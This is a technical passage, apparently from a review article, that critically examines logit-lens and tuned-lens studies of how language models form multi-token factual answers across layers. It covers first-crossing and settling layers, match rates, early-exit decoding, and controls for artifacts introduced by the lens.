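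The gap between single-token and multi-token answers is harder to interpret than the gap between positions. Tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole and split rare ones, so single-token answers are likely to be more common words. They may also answer different kinds of question, such as which language a person speaks rather than where that person was born. Both differences could affect the layer at which an answer appears, apart from any effect of its length. Llama3-8B has a much larger vocabulary than Pythia, so some answers that are one token in Llama3-8B are probably two or more in Pythia. This makes it difficult to compare the 10-layer gap in Pythia with the 5-layer gap in Llama3-8B.

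To check the definition, Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis using the last crossing instead of the first, which amounts to using the settling layer. They report qualitatively similar results, in plots without stated averages. This makes it unlikely that later tokens look early only because they briefly reach the top and then drop. They also measured the share of prompts on which a layer's top token matches the final output, and the result is consistent with this.

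### Parts of speech as a yardstick

A layer number such as 27 is easier to judge next to the layers at which ordinary words appear. Gupta and colleagues gave each model 100,000 openings of Wikipedia passages per part of speech, cut off at random points. They classified the word that the model predicted next and traced it back through the layers in the same way. Determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns appeared closer to layer 20. For Pythia, the approximate averages line up as follows:

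| Token that the model writes | First reaches rank 1 |
|---|---|
| Determiner | layer 5 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | layer 12 |
| Single-token answer | layer 15 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | layer 20 |
| Adjective, verb or noun | close to layer 20 |
| First token of a multi-token answer | layer 25 |
| First token of a three-token answer | layer 27 |

Gupta and colleagues stress that facts take more layers to appear than function words. In the same data, single-token facts in Pythia appear in somewhat earlier layers than ordinary content words, and only the first tokens of longer answers appear later. The comparison is rough because an encyclopedia passage cut at a random point usually allows many continuations, while a factual prompt allows few.

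Function words may also appear in early layers partly because of the first-crossing measure. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus. If the model's final output is "the", an early default guess of "the" counts as correct. The settling check partly corrects for this, because a default guess that other words replace partway through settles late. Function words still came first by that measure, but a default guess that is never replaced counts as early under both definitions.

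*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) provides related evidence that does not rely on a lens. It studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly, with each token leaving the loop once its state stops changing. In the larger of two experiments, the average exit depth was 3.58 for spaces, 3.81 for numerals, 4.16 for punctuation and 4.25 for words. Spaces also left first in the smaller experiment, but numerals left last. These results only partly parallel those from Pythia, since punctuation and words exit at nearly the same depth and the classes don't separate determiners from nouns.

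### Different facts at different positions

An appendix to the study by Gupta and colleagues lists how many distinct prompts lie behind each average:

| Model | One token | Two tokens: first | Two tokens: second | Three tokens: first | Three tokens: second | Three tokens: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1,385 | 285 | 2,190 | 98 | 480 | 631 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,397 | 353 | 2,085 | 409 | 846 | 924 |
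| Llama2-7B | 1,705 | 820 | 2,260 | 320 | 710 | 690 |
| Llama3-8B | 1,868 | 1,086 | 2,378 | 353 | 756 | 724 |

For two-token answers in Pythia, the first-token curve averages over 353 prompts and the second-token curve over 2,085. At most 17% of the prompts in the second-token curve can therefore also count toward the first-token curve. The overlap is at most 13% in GPT2-XL and at most 46% in Llama3-8B.

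The paper describes letting the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has, then comparing its output with that answer. The unequal counts suggest teacher forcing instead, with each position scored separately, but the paper does not confirm this. If teacher forcing was used, the second-token group contains many facts that the model would have gotten wrong on its own.

The effect on the averages could be large. For three-token answers in Pythia, suppose that all 409 facts in the first-token group are also in the second-token and third-token groups. Let $x$ be the average layer for the extra facts at a later position. At the second position there are 437 extra facts, and the overall average is 20, so the 409 matched facts would average

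$$\frac{846 \times 20 - 437x}{409}.$$

This equals 27, the average for first tokens, if $x$ is about 13. That value is plausible for tokens that complete a familiar phrase, since third tokens average 12. The extra facts could therefore account for the whole seven-layer gap between first and second tokens.

The result for the third token is more reliable. The matched facts would average $(924 \times 12 - 515x)/409$, where $x$ is the average layer at which the extra third tokens appear. This reaches 27 only if $x$ is about 0.1, which is before the first layer. If the extra third tokens appeared at layer 5, as early as determiners, the matched ones would average about layer 21; if they appeared at layer 10, the average would be about 15. Third tokens would still appear earlier than first tokens, by 6 to 12 layers instead of 15. This limit is weaker if many of the 409 facts drop out at the third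 position, although a model that starts a name correctly will usually finish it.

The bias could also make the published gap too small. Some of the extra facts may involve obscure names whose later tokens appear late even when the model gets them right, so the gap for matched facts would be larger. The Llama3-8B results are somewhat reassuring, because its groups for two-token answers can overlap far more than Pythia's and first tokens still appear much later.

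A matched comparison would keep only the facts for which the model writes the entire answer correctly without help. For each fact, one would subtract the second token's first-crossing layer from the first token's, then report the average and spread of these differences. The samples would be small, with at most 353 two-token and 409 three-token facts for Pythia and at most 98 three-token facts for GPT2-XL. Counting each distinct answer once would also help, because a frequent answer such as "United Kingdom" could otherwise dominate the average. Comparing single-token with multi-token answers would also require matching them on the type of question and on how common the names are.

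### Settling in newer models

The four models in the fact-recall study date from 2019 to 2024. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to find the layer at which each token settled at rank 1 in six open models released in 2024 and 2025. The models continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and movies, always choosing the most probable token. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, half of the tokens settled at layer 21 of 24 or later.

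In a model like that, most tokens leave little room for a 15-layer difference between the first and third tokens of a name. But Hu did not separate names from other text, and the logit lens tends to show the final token later than a tuned lens does because it isn't trained to anticipate the output. The low figure for Llama-3.1-8B, the only base model in the group, may partly reflect the text it wrote. On one prompt it fell into a loop, which is easy to continue, and used only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily on some prompts.

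How models rank by how early they settle depends on whether the measure compares all the scores or only the top token. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how many layers a model could skip if it stopped as soon as its scores resembled the final ones. They allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points and gave the stopping rule access to the final scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama3-8B only 0.2%, which fits a trend toward later settling in newer models. But gpt-oss-20B could skip 7.3%, the most of the six models compared, even though its tokens settled latest in Hu's test. Its scores as a whole resemble the final ones early, while the highest-scoring tokens have similar scores and keep changing order in later layers.

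Restricting the choice of answers also affects the results. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranked only the labels of four answer options against one another and looked for the layer where the average rank of the label that eventually ranked first improved most steeply. In four models, this layer was between 56% and 80% of the way up, and it was mostly the same for every dataset. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on one set of commonsense questions jumped from 26%, about chance level, to 87% at that layer and then barely changed.

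For factual answers, Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found a similar jump without decoding tokens. Rana averaged the states of all questions that a model gave the same answer to, such as "Argentina", and checked whether the state for a new question was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions for which it was rose from 32% to 71% between layers 14 and 15 of 32. Across four models, the jump came 47% to 71% of the way through the layers. The jump in Llama-3.1-8B is earlier than the layers around 20 and 25 that Gupta and colleagues report for the closely related Llama3-8B, partly because Rana's task is easier. Rana's method chooses among 10 to 24 known answers, while a token must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary to reach rank 1.

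Information can also be present long before a lens shows it. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, decoded two Qwen3 models with the J-lens on the prompt "3\*2+2=". In the smaller model, the intermediate result 6 appeared at two layers, and the answer 8 appeared from the next layer on. In the larger model, nothing readable appeared until the last two layers. Yet a simple classifier trained on a separate arithmetic task recovered partial sums from the larger model's ninth layer with 94% accuracy, so the model may have computed what it needed for the answer much earlier than the J-lens readout suggests.

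Chen and colleagues saw a pattern within a single text that resembles the one for names. In an answer by gpt-oss-120B, the decoded distribution was already close to the final one at shallow layers for words such as "and" and "is", but only at deep layers for the answer "13". After "13" had appeared once in the text, later occurrences could be decoded at progressively earlier layers. This is one example, but it suggests that a token can appear at an earlier layer when the text already contains what the model needs to produce it, as is the case for the third token of a name.

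*Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the settling layer depends on the decoder. It compares the logit lens and the J-lens with LexFrame, a method that passes a middle state through the model's own remaining layers while limiting how much information the state can collect from other positions. In SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, the two lenses agreed stably with the model's final top token over at most the last 11% of the layers, on average. The version of LexFrame that lets the state attend to earlier positions, but stops those positions from exchanging further information, agreed over the last 82% and 81%, respectively. Its readings settle earlier largely because it does most of the remaining computation itself. A method that ran all the remaining layers unchanged would return the model's output from every layer, so every token would settle at layer 1.

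## How agreement with the final output is measured

Researchers measure agreement by comparing one layer's decoded predictions with the model's final output over many prompts, whereas they find first-crossing and settling layers by following one token through all the layers. They use agreement measures to judge lenses, check trajectories and estimate how many layers a model could skip.

### Top tokens, candidate sets and distributions

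The top-1 match rate is the share of prompts on which a layer's top-ranked token is the one the model finally outputs. For $N$ prompts, with $t_n^{\ell}$ as the top-ranked token on prompt $n$ after layer $\ell$,

$$M(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[t_n^{\ell} = t_n^{L}\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The remaining share, $1 - M(\ell)$, is the decision flip rate.

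Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked final tokens that are also in the layer's top $k$, in any order. Wei and colleagues use $k = 10$. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser version of the match rate, Precision@$k$, which counts a match if the layer's top token is anywhere in the final top $k$. KL divergence takes every token's probability into account.

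These measures can order the same layers differently. Suppose that the vocabulary has four tokens and that a lens gives one of three readouts at a middle layer (invented values):

| Readout | New | Manhattan | the | Paris | Top token matches | Top-2 overlap | KL divergence from the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | yes | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes | 1 of 2 | 1.33 |
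| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 | no | 2 of 2 | 0.004 |
| Flat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 | no | 1 of 2 | 0.14 |

Of the three readouts, only the overconfident one has the same top token as the final output, but its divergence from that output is by far the largest. The near-tie readout is almost identical to the final output but counts as a miss because its top token is different.

Values from different papers are rarely comparable because divergence is computed differently. The table uses the final output as the reference distribution, as the training of the tuned lens does, and gives 1.33 for the overconfident readout. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and would give 0.20. Hu uses the layer's distribution as the reference, which would give 0.69. Hu also stores only the 256 most probable tokens per layer and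 assigns a probability of $10^{-9}$ to any token missing from one of the two lists. If a token has a probability of 0.1 at the middle layer but is missing from the final list, it alone adds about 1.8 nats.

Such disagreements also occur in real models. Wei and colleagues found that in Qwen2-7B, the scores at most layers had a low or negative cosine similarity to the final scores, although the top-10 overlap rose in later layers. Some of the top candidates therefore matched those in the final output, but their relative scores differed.

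### The match-rate experiment

Gupta and colleagues computed match rates for the answer tokens in their fact-recall study, again with the tuned lens. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the rate was much higher for the second token of two-token answers and the third token of three-token answers than for first tokens. The other three models gave similar results. In the same test on ordinary text, the top token at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to match the model's final token when that token was a determiner, preposition or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective.

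Match and flip rates add up to 100% only if they cover the same prompts. Gupta and colleagues group match rates by the model's final output token, but flip rates by the token that a layer ranks first. At Pythia's first layer, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75% of the top-ranked ones, and later layers replace almost 80% of these guesses. The remaining guesses cover about 15% of all prompts. About a third of the final outputs are also among those ten tokens, so the first layer already matches roughly 45% of those outputs (0.15/0.33). The flip and match rates for these tokens therefore add up to about 125%.

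The part-of-speech pattern may not hold for other tasks. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports nearly the reverse for German-to-English translation, where the best layer for stopping was lower for nouns and proper nouns than for determiners and punctuation. This may be because the German sentence already contains the noun to translate, while the choice of an English article depends on more of the context.

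### Why the match rate is not independent evidence

Gupta and colleagues call these tests early-exiting experiments, present them as validation of the trajectories, and list them among their causal manipulations. But the model still runs all its layers, and the lens decodes the same kind of intermediate states as before, so the tests don't manipulate anything inside the model.

The match rate also follows largely from the first-crossing and settling layers. Consider the token that the model finally outputs on each prompt. If it has settled at rank 1 by layer $\ell$, it ranks first at layer $\ell$. If it ranks first at layer $\ell$, it has crossed rank 1 at least once by then. With $F_1$ and $S_1$ as the first-crossing and settling layers for rank 1,

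$$\mathrm{share}(S_1 \le \ell)\;\le\; M(\ell)\;\le\;\mathrm{share}(F_1 \le \ell).$$

In an example with ten tokens at layer 12, four rank first and will stay there, one ranks first but will drop back for a while, two ranked first earlier but don't now, and three have never ranked first. The settled share is 40%, the match rate is 50% and the crossed share is 70%.

A similar relation holds for the averages. A token fails to rank first at no fewer than $F_1 - 1$ layers and at no more than $S_1 - 1$. Averaging over all tokens in an $L$-layer model gives

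$$\overline{F_1}\;\le\; 1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\big(1 - M(\ell)\big)\;\le\;\overline{S_1}.$$

For the first tokens of three-token answers in Pythia, the average first-crossing layer is about 27. The flip rates of the 31 layers before the last must add up to at least 26, so the match rate averages at most 16% over those layers. The published trajectory therefore already implied a low match-rate curve for these tokens. Third tokens first cross around layer 12, so their average match rate can be as high as about 65%.

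The experiment could have revealed that many tokens rank first in an early layer and then lose that rank, but the settling-layer plots already test for that. If the match rates use the same prompts as the trajectories, they also compare different facts at different positions, as the original averages do. And if the tuned lens ranks "City" first by adding something the model does not use, both the match rate and the trajectory rise.

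Independent evidence would have to come from something other than these ranks, such as the model's output after an intervention. Gupta and colleagues run a test of this kind for multiple-choice questions by copying states from one run into another, but they report none for fact recall.

### Decoding a layer and stopping there

In the match-rate test, the model runs all its layers at every position, and only the decoding uses a middle layer. Early exit, a technique for saving computation, skips the layers after the one it decodes. Whether the two give the same result depends on how the exit layer varies from token to token.

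Suppose a model always stops at layer 12, for both the prompt and the answer. The attention block in layer 12 takes as input only what layer 11 produced at the current and earlier positions, so deeper layers cannot affect it. On the same text, the shortened model would therefore have the same states that the lens decodes, and its next token would match the full model's at the measured match rate.

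However, the texts soon diverge. After one mismatch, the shortened model continues from its own token, while the match-rate test continues from the supplied token. With a match rate of 0.9 and independent errors, the shortened model would reproduce a 20-token passage only 12% of the time.

Another problem is that most early-exit methods let each token stop at a different layer, so a later token may need states that were never computed. Suppose a decoder produces the three tokens of "New York City" at layers 27, 20 and 12, the averages for Pythia. It then computes the state at the preceding word "in" up to layer 27, at "New" up to layer 20 and at "York" up to layer 12. This works within the name because every earlier position is computed to a deeper layer than the current one. But if the next word after the name needs 20 layers, its attention blocks from layer 14 onward have no state to read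 at "York".

*River-LLM* (2026) calls this "KV Cache Absence", after the keys and values, which are vectors that attention computes from each state and stores for later tokens. The existing SkipDecode method avoids the gap by never letting a token exit at a later layer than the token before it. The averages for a three-token name happen to fit that rule, but ordinary text does not, because it mixes function words and content words.

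Another solution is to copy the exit layer's state to all the layers above it. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) does this, which introduces some error. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) cites a finding that such copying does no harm in small T5 models. But *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, and copying is the method that fails there. A high match rate on separate tokens therefore doesn't show how well a model would write if it actually stopped early.

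Agreement thresholds don't transfer between models either. When Wei and colleagues tested layer skipping on MMLU, Llama2-7B could stop once its scores had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the final ones. The threshold was 0.91 for Llama3-8B and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2-7B it was 1.00, which left no layers to skip.

The choice of measure also matters. On a set of school mathematics problems, a loose threshold on the scores let Qwen3-8B skip many layers but severely reduced its accuracy. Thresholds on top-10 overlap preserved accuracy but let the model skip very few layers.

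### Saturation and linear shortcuts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had already described tokens that become fixed before the last layer when the fact-recall study appeared. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, they called an update a saturation event if the model's final token ranks first after it and stays first. The layer where this happens is the settling layer for rank 1. In 2,000 Wikipedia examples, they counted 1,184 saturation events caused by MLP blocks before the last layer of WikiLM, a 16-layer model, and 1,579 in a 24-layer GPT-2.

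One rule for stopping early selects a layer based on the most active parts of the MLP blocks. In WikiLM, the token at the selected layer matched the model's final token in 94.1% of cases, and the rule saved 20% of the layers in those cases. This supports the idea that some of the later computation does not change the top token. However, unlike most language models, WikiLM uses whole words as tokens and applies no normalization after its MLP updates.

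Yom Din and colleagues tested how much of the remaining computation one matrix could replace. For each layer of the 48-layer GPT-2, they used linear regression on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences to predict the final state from that layer's state. Their map resembles a tuned lens without the added vector, but it is fitted to the final state instead of the final probabilities. In early layers, its top token matched the model's output in 28% to 45% of cases. Up to layer 44, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's on the same states. The match rate therefore depends on the lens, as the first-crossing layer does.

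In an early-exit test on the 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues stopped running layers once the gap between the two highest token probabilities was large enough. At 95% agreement with the full model, this skipped 13.8% of the layers with the regression and 5.9% with the logit lens. Each test prediction came from a single position, so the scores don't reflect how the missing states from skipped layers would affect later tokens.

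In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended saturation to lower ranks. The second saturation layer is the layer after which the second-ranked token no longer changes, and lower ranks are defined the same way. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and kept only the cases where the top token settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top token settled first, then the second, then the third. If this holds more widely, top-$k$ overlap should tend to reach its final value later than the match rate.

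Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the order as a series of tasks in which the model determines one token and then the next. But they found a similar order, up to the fourth token, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. They take this as a sign that the order is built into the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the highest scores in a large vocabulary tend to lie further apart than those just below them, so small updates are less likely to change which token ranks first. Under either explanation, lens ranks can show an orderly pattern without a learned procedure.

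They also tested their account by copying states between runs. They took two positions where the model predicts the same word but settles on it at different layers, and copied a state from the earlier-settling position into the run of the later-settling one. When the copied state came from the saturation layer or later, the top token usually settled at the layer where they inserted it. States from before saturation almost never did this. This is evidence that later layers tend to preserve a token that already ranks first. It is weaker evidence for a separate signal that switches tasks, because the copied state already decoded to the predicted word.

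These studies mostly used models from 2022 or earlier, which may have reached agreement with their final output at earlier layers than current models do. Training seems to reduce this early agreement. Wei and colleagues compared Pythia-12B checkpoints from different stages of training and found that, by the end, the middle layers had formed a plateau of low similarity to the final output. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning delayed agreement to even later layers.

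### Agreement on a whole name

Whole-name agreement is the share of names for which every token matches. It can't be calculated from these per-token rates alone. Suppose that at some layer the match rates for the three tokens of a set of names are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, with the correct earlier tokens in place. Whole-name agreement could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how often the mismatches occur in the same names.

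It cannot exceed 0.6, because the first token alone fails for 40% of the names. It reaches 0.6 if every name that fails at a later token also fails at the first. The lowest value occurs if no name fails twice. The failures then cover 40%, 20% and 10% of the names without overlap, and 30% of the names remain. In general, for $n$ tokens with match rates $m_1, \dots, m_n$,

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i - (n-1)\Big)\;\le\; M_{\text{name}}\;\le\;\min_i m_i.$$

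If failures at different positions were independent, the rate of complete matches would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. The true rate is probably higher, because a well-known name is likely to be easy at every position. But the three rates are compatible with any value from 0.3 to 0.6, so a study has to count complete matches directly.

The formula is also valid only if all three rates are measured on the same names, and the published curves probably aren't. A high match rate for third tokens could come largely from names that the first-token curve leaves out, so the curves do not give valid limits for whole-name agreement.

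KL divergence extends to names in a different way. For a two-token name, the divergence between the joint distributions is

$$D(P_{12}\,\|\,Q_{12}) = D(P_1\,\|\,Q_1) + \sum_v P_1(v)\,D\big(P_{2\mid v}\,\|\,Q_{2\mid v}\big),$$

where $P$ is the final output, $Q$ is the layer's readout and $v$ runs over all possible first tokens. Teacher forcing supplies only one of the terms in the sum, such as the one for $v$ = "New". Adding the divergences at the two positions therefore measures agreement along the correct name, not agreement over all names the model might write.

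Complete agreement is not evidence that the layer holds the name as a unit, because the three matches come from three different states, at "in", "New" and "York", and at the last two, part of the name is already in the text.

### Agreement with the output and with the truth

All of these measures compare a layer with the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. If a model answers "Paris" when asked where the Statue of Liberty is, a layer that ranks "Paris" first counts as a match, and one that ranks "New" (the start of "New York") first counts as a miss. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on family-relation puzzles fell from 50% at a middle layer to 10% at the last. The middle layer was therefore right and the output wrong on at least 40% of the puzzles, so the two could match on at most 60%.

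Early-exit studies use both standards, so comparing their percentages can be misleading. Geva and colleagues' 94.1% measures agreement with the model's own output. Lioubashevski and colleagues report 40.0% for their best exit rule on GPT2-XL, but this is accuracy at predicting the next word of the text, which the full model often gets wrong too.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, separated the two standards for factual recall. They asked Llama2-7B-chat for the same fact in different words and selected facts that it got right with one wording and wrong with another. With the logit lens, they measured how often each token ranked first at a given layer before the output. They took the highest such share for each type of fact and averaged these peaks:

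| Token followed | Ranks first | Ranks in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, when the model gives it | 78% | 93% |
| Wrong output, when the model errs | 68% | 93% |
| Correct answer, when the model errs | 31% | 57% |

By the top-five measure, intermediate layers agree with wrong outputs as much as with correct ones. The last row shows that the right answer sometimes ranks first in a middle layer and then drops, but in most failures it never ranks first.

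The way agreement changes across layers is more informative than its level. Under the tuned lens, correct answers mostly emerged around layer 20 of 32, while wrong outputs were often visible earlier. One such output was a statement that a person's profession was "not clear" from the information provided. Its first token is a common word that a lens could rank highly without any information about the person. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on these changes in agreement, and it detected wrong answers with 88% success.

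The two standards are the same for Gupta and colleagues' main results, because they kept only correct answers. To study wrong answers, they used Gemini 2.5 to find outputs that stated a false fact and to mark where the answer ended. The second token of a two-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first in all four models, and the third token of a three-token answer also appeared earlier than the first. But the first tokens of multi-token answers did not appear later than single-token answers, as they had when the answers were correct. Early agreement on "York" after "New" is therefore not evidence that New York is the right answer.

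## Does the trajectory describe the model or the lens?

A trained lens can translate a prediction that the state already contains, or it can compute a new one from partial information in the state and regularities in its training text. A plot of ranks looks the same in both cases. The first few layers are the best place to look for the difference, because the state there contains the least information about the answer and the lens has to add the most.

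### Frequent tokens at the first layer

Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most frequent tokens account for more than 75% of top-ranked tokens at Pythia-6.9B's first layer, compared with about a third of final outputs. They conclude that language models are "early statistical guessers". They argue that attention has gathered little context by the first layers, and that the middle MLP blocks that supply factual knowledge have not yet run. Without information about the prompt, the best guess is a common token, since the ten most frequent ones make up about a quarter of the text. They add that pretraining naturally produces this strategy.

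That last step is doubtful because pretraining scores only the last layer's prediction, so it doesn't directly reward a first-layer state for decoding to a sensible guess. The tuned lens, however, is trained to produce sensible guesses at every layer.

The logit lens, which isn't trained, gives nearly the opposite result. Most of its top tokens in early layers are outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing on early states. That is plausible, because a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would fall outside that thousand 98% of the time. Such noisy results therefore neither support nor refute the claim about frequent tokens.

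### What a lens predicts when it extracts nothing

Suppose that a lens ignores the state and returns the same distribution $q$ for every prompt. Let $p_n$ be the model's final output on prompt $n$, and $\bar p$ the average of these outputs over all $N$ prompts. Because $\ln(p_n/q) = \ln(p_n/\bar p) + \ln(\bar p/q)$, the average KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} D_{KL}(p_n \,\|\, q) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} D_{KL}(p_n \,\|\, \bar p) \;+\; D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

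The first part does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only if $q = \bar p$, so the best fixed guess is the model's average output. On average, a well-trained model gives each token a probability about equal to its share of the text, so a lens that extracts nothing will rank the most common token first on every prompt.

An example with three prompts and invented values shows how misleading this can be:

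| Distribution | the | New | Paris | tennis | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, prompt 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | New |
| Final output, prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Paris |
| Final output, prompt 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | tennis |
| Best fixed guess, every prompt | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | the |

The lens ranks "the" first all three times, but the model never outputs it. A researcher who took the readout literally would report that the model first predicts "the" and then changes its prediction.

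A lens that extracts a little information follows the same rule within smaller groups of prompts. If it detects only that the last token was a preposition, its best prediction is the model's average output after prepositions, where "the" probably ranks first again. If it detects that the answer will be a color, it should favor the colors the model outputs most often in such contexts.

Pythia's first-layer lens probably does something of this kind. If it ignored the state completely, one common token would take first place every time, and the share of top-ten tokens would be 100% instead of 75%. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives comparable figures for a 12-layer model, as the percentage of 204,800 tokens that each lens predicted correctly:

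| State decoded | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The token "the" makes up 4–5% of Wikipedia, so always guessing "the" would do about as well as the tuned lens does on embeddings. One layer later, the tuned lens does roughly twice as well, so it must be using something in the state, perhaps little more than the identity of the current token. For instance, "Lincoln" already ranks first after "Abraham" at the first layer.

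### The two controls

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks to see whether the lens causes the pattern. In the first, they averaged each token's probability over many prompts at four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B and compared these averages with those at the final layer. The tuned lens's averages matched the final ones, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens does not add probability to frequent tokens.

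This check rules out a lens that inflates common tokens beyond their usual share, but not one that ignores the state, because such a lens returns exactly the average output. In the three-prompt example, the average probability of "the" is 0.4 both at the final layer and in the fixed guess, so the lens passes.

Belrose and colleagues used the same comparison to define an unbiased lens. They found the logit lens off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the tuned lens by much less. Training pushes the tuned lens toward the right averages whether or not it learns anything about individual prompts. The claim about early guesses depends on which token ranks first on each prompt, which can't be determined from averages.

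In a second, more demanding check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. This gave "the" about as much influence on training as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. In early layers, "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token, far ahead of the tokens in that frequency range.

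If a lens ignores the state but can set each token's score separately, and the loss gives token $v$ a weight $w_v$, the lens's best fixed guess is proportional to $w_v\,\bar p(v)$. With a weight of 0.001, "the" would fall from its average probability of 0.045 to about 0.00005 and almost never rank first. But it stayed near the top, so its own term in the loss can't be the whole explanation.

But a real tuned lens cannot set each token's score independently, because its added vector has only 4,096 components in Pythia-6.9B and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The scores of tokens with similar rows in the unembedding matrix rise and fall together. The other very frequent tokens kept their full weight in training, and a vector that raises the score of "a" may well raise that of "the" too.

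The paper describes masking the contribution of "the" to the loss, which could mean dropping the positions where the model outputs "the" or reducing the token's term at every position. If positions were dropped, "the" would still have been a strong runner-up at the remaining positions, so it would have stayed high in their average output.

Gupta and colleagues also cite the pattern's change with depth as evidence that it comes from the model. They train the lens for each layer separately with the same loss, so they would expect an artifact to appear at every layer, but frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. However, the derivation above predicts that an artifact would also fade with depth. The lens does best by predicting the average only where the state gives little help. In later layers it can reduce the divergence further by using the state, so it relies less on the average.

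Work on probes (classifiers trained to extract some property from a model's states) offers a better control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a property that a state encodes from one that a probe merely computes from it. It recommends comparing a probe with one trained on random labels or random representations.

One could train a tuned lens as usual but pair every state with the final output from an unrelated prompt. This shuffled lens could learn only the average output. If its top tokens at layer 1 looked much like those of the ordinary lens, there would be little reason to attribute those tokens to the model.

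### The bias term in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A more direct approach is to analyze the tuned lens itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, numbering the model's layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. They computed the direction in the state that each lens responds to for a given token. From layer 0 to layer 33, the logit lens and tuned lens directions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the two lenses almost never ranked the same token first.

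The added vector accounted for the discrepancy. Removing it reduced the KL divergence between the two readouts almost to zero. The tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity in these layers, so its whole advantage over the logit lens came from a vector that is the same for every prompt, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as the lens "ignoring the input".

If Pythia's first layers are similar, the frequent tokens come from the lens. Later layers replace 80% of the first-layer guesses, but these replacements would not be revisions by the model, because the guesses came from the lens. Gupta and colleagues would still be right that specific predictions form only in later layers, but not that the model starts with a guess of its own.

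The result is weaker evidence about what the early states contain. Training starts from the identity, takes few steps and penalizes large weights. A matrix could therefore stay near the identity because no linear map helps, or because training did not find one that does. The J-lens doesn't help distinguish these explanations, since its readouts in these layers are also mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack readable content or hold it in a form that an averaged Jacobian misses.

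### Agreement with the output and recovery of hidden steps

The tuned lens can also show an answer in middle layers before the model has computed it. One test prompt for Claude requires the model to identify Mars before it can give the color "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns only fragments. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

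Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. The guess is still fixed, but for prompts with a similar kind of answer rather than for all prompts. A first-crossing layer of 38 for "red" would then be a correct prediction of the output, but it would place the answer before the step it depends on.

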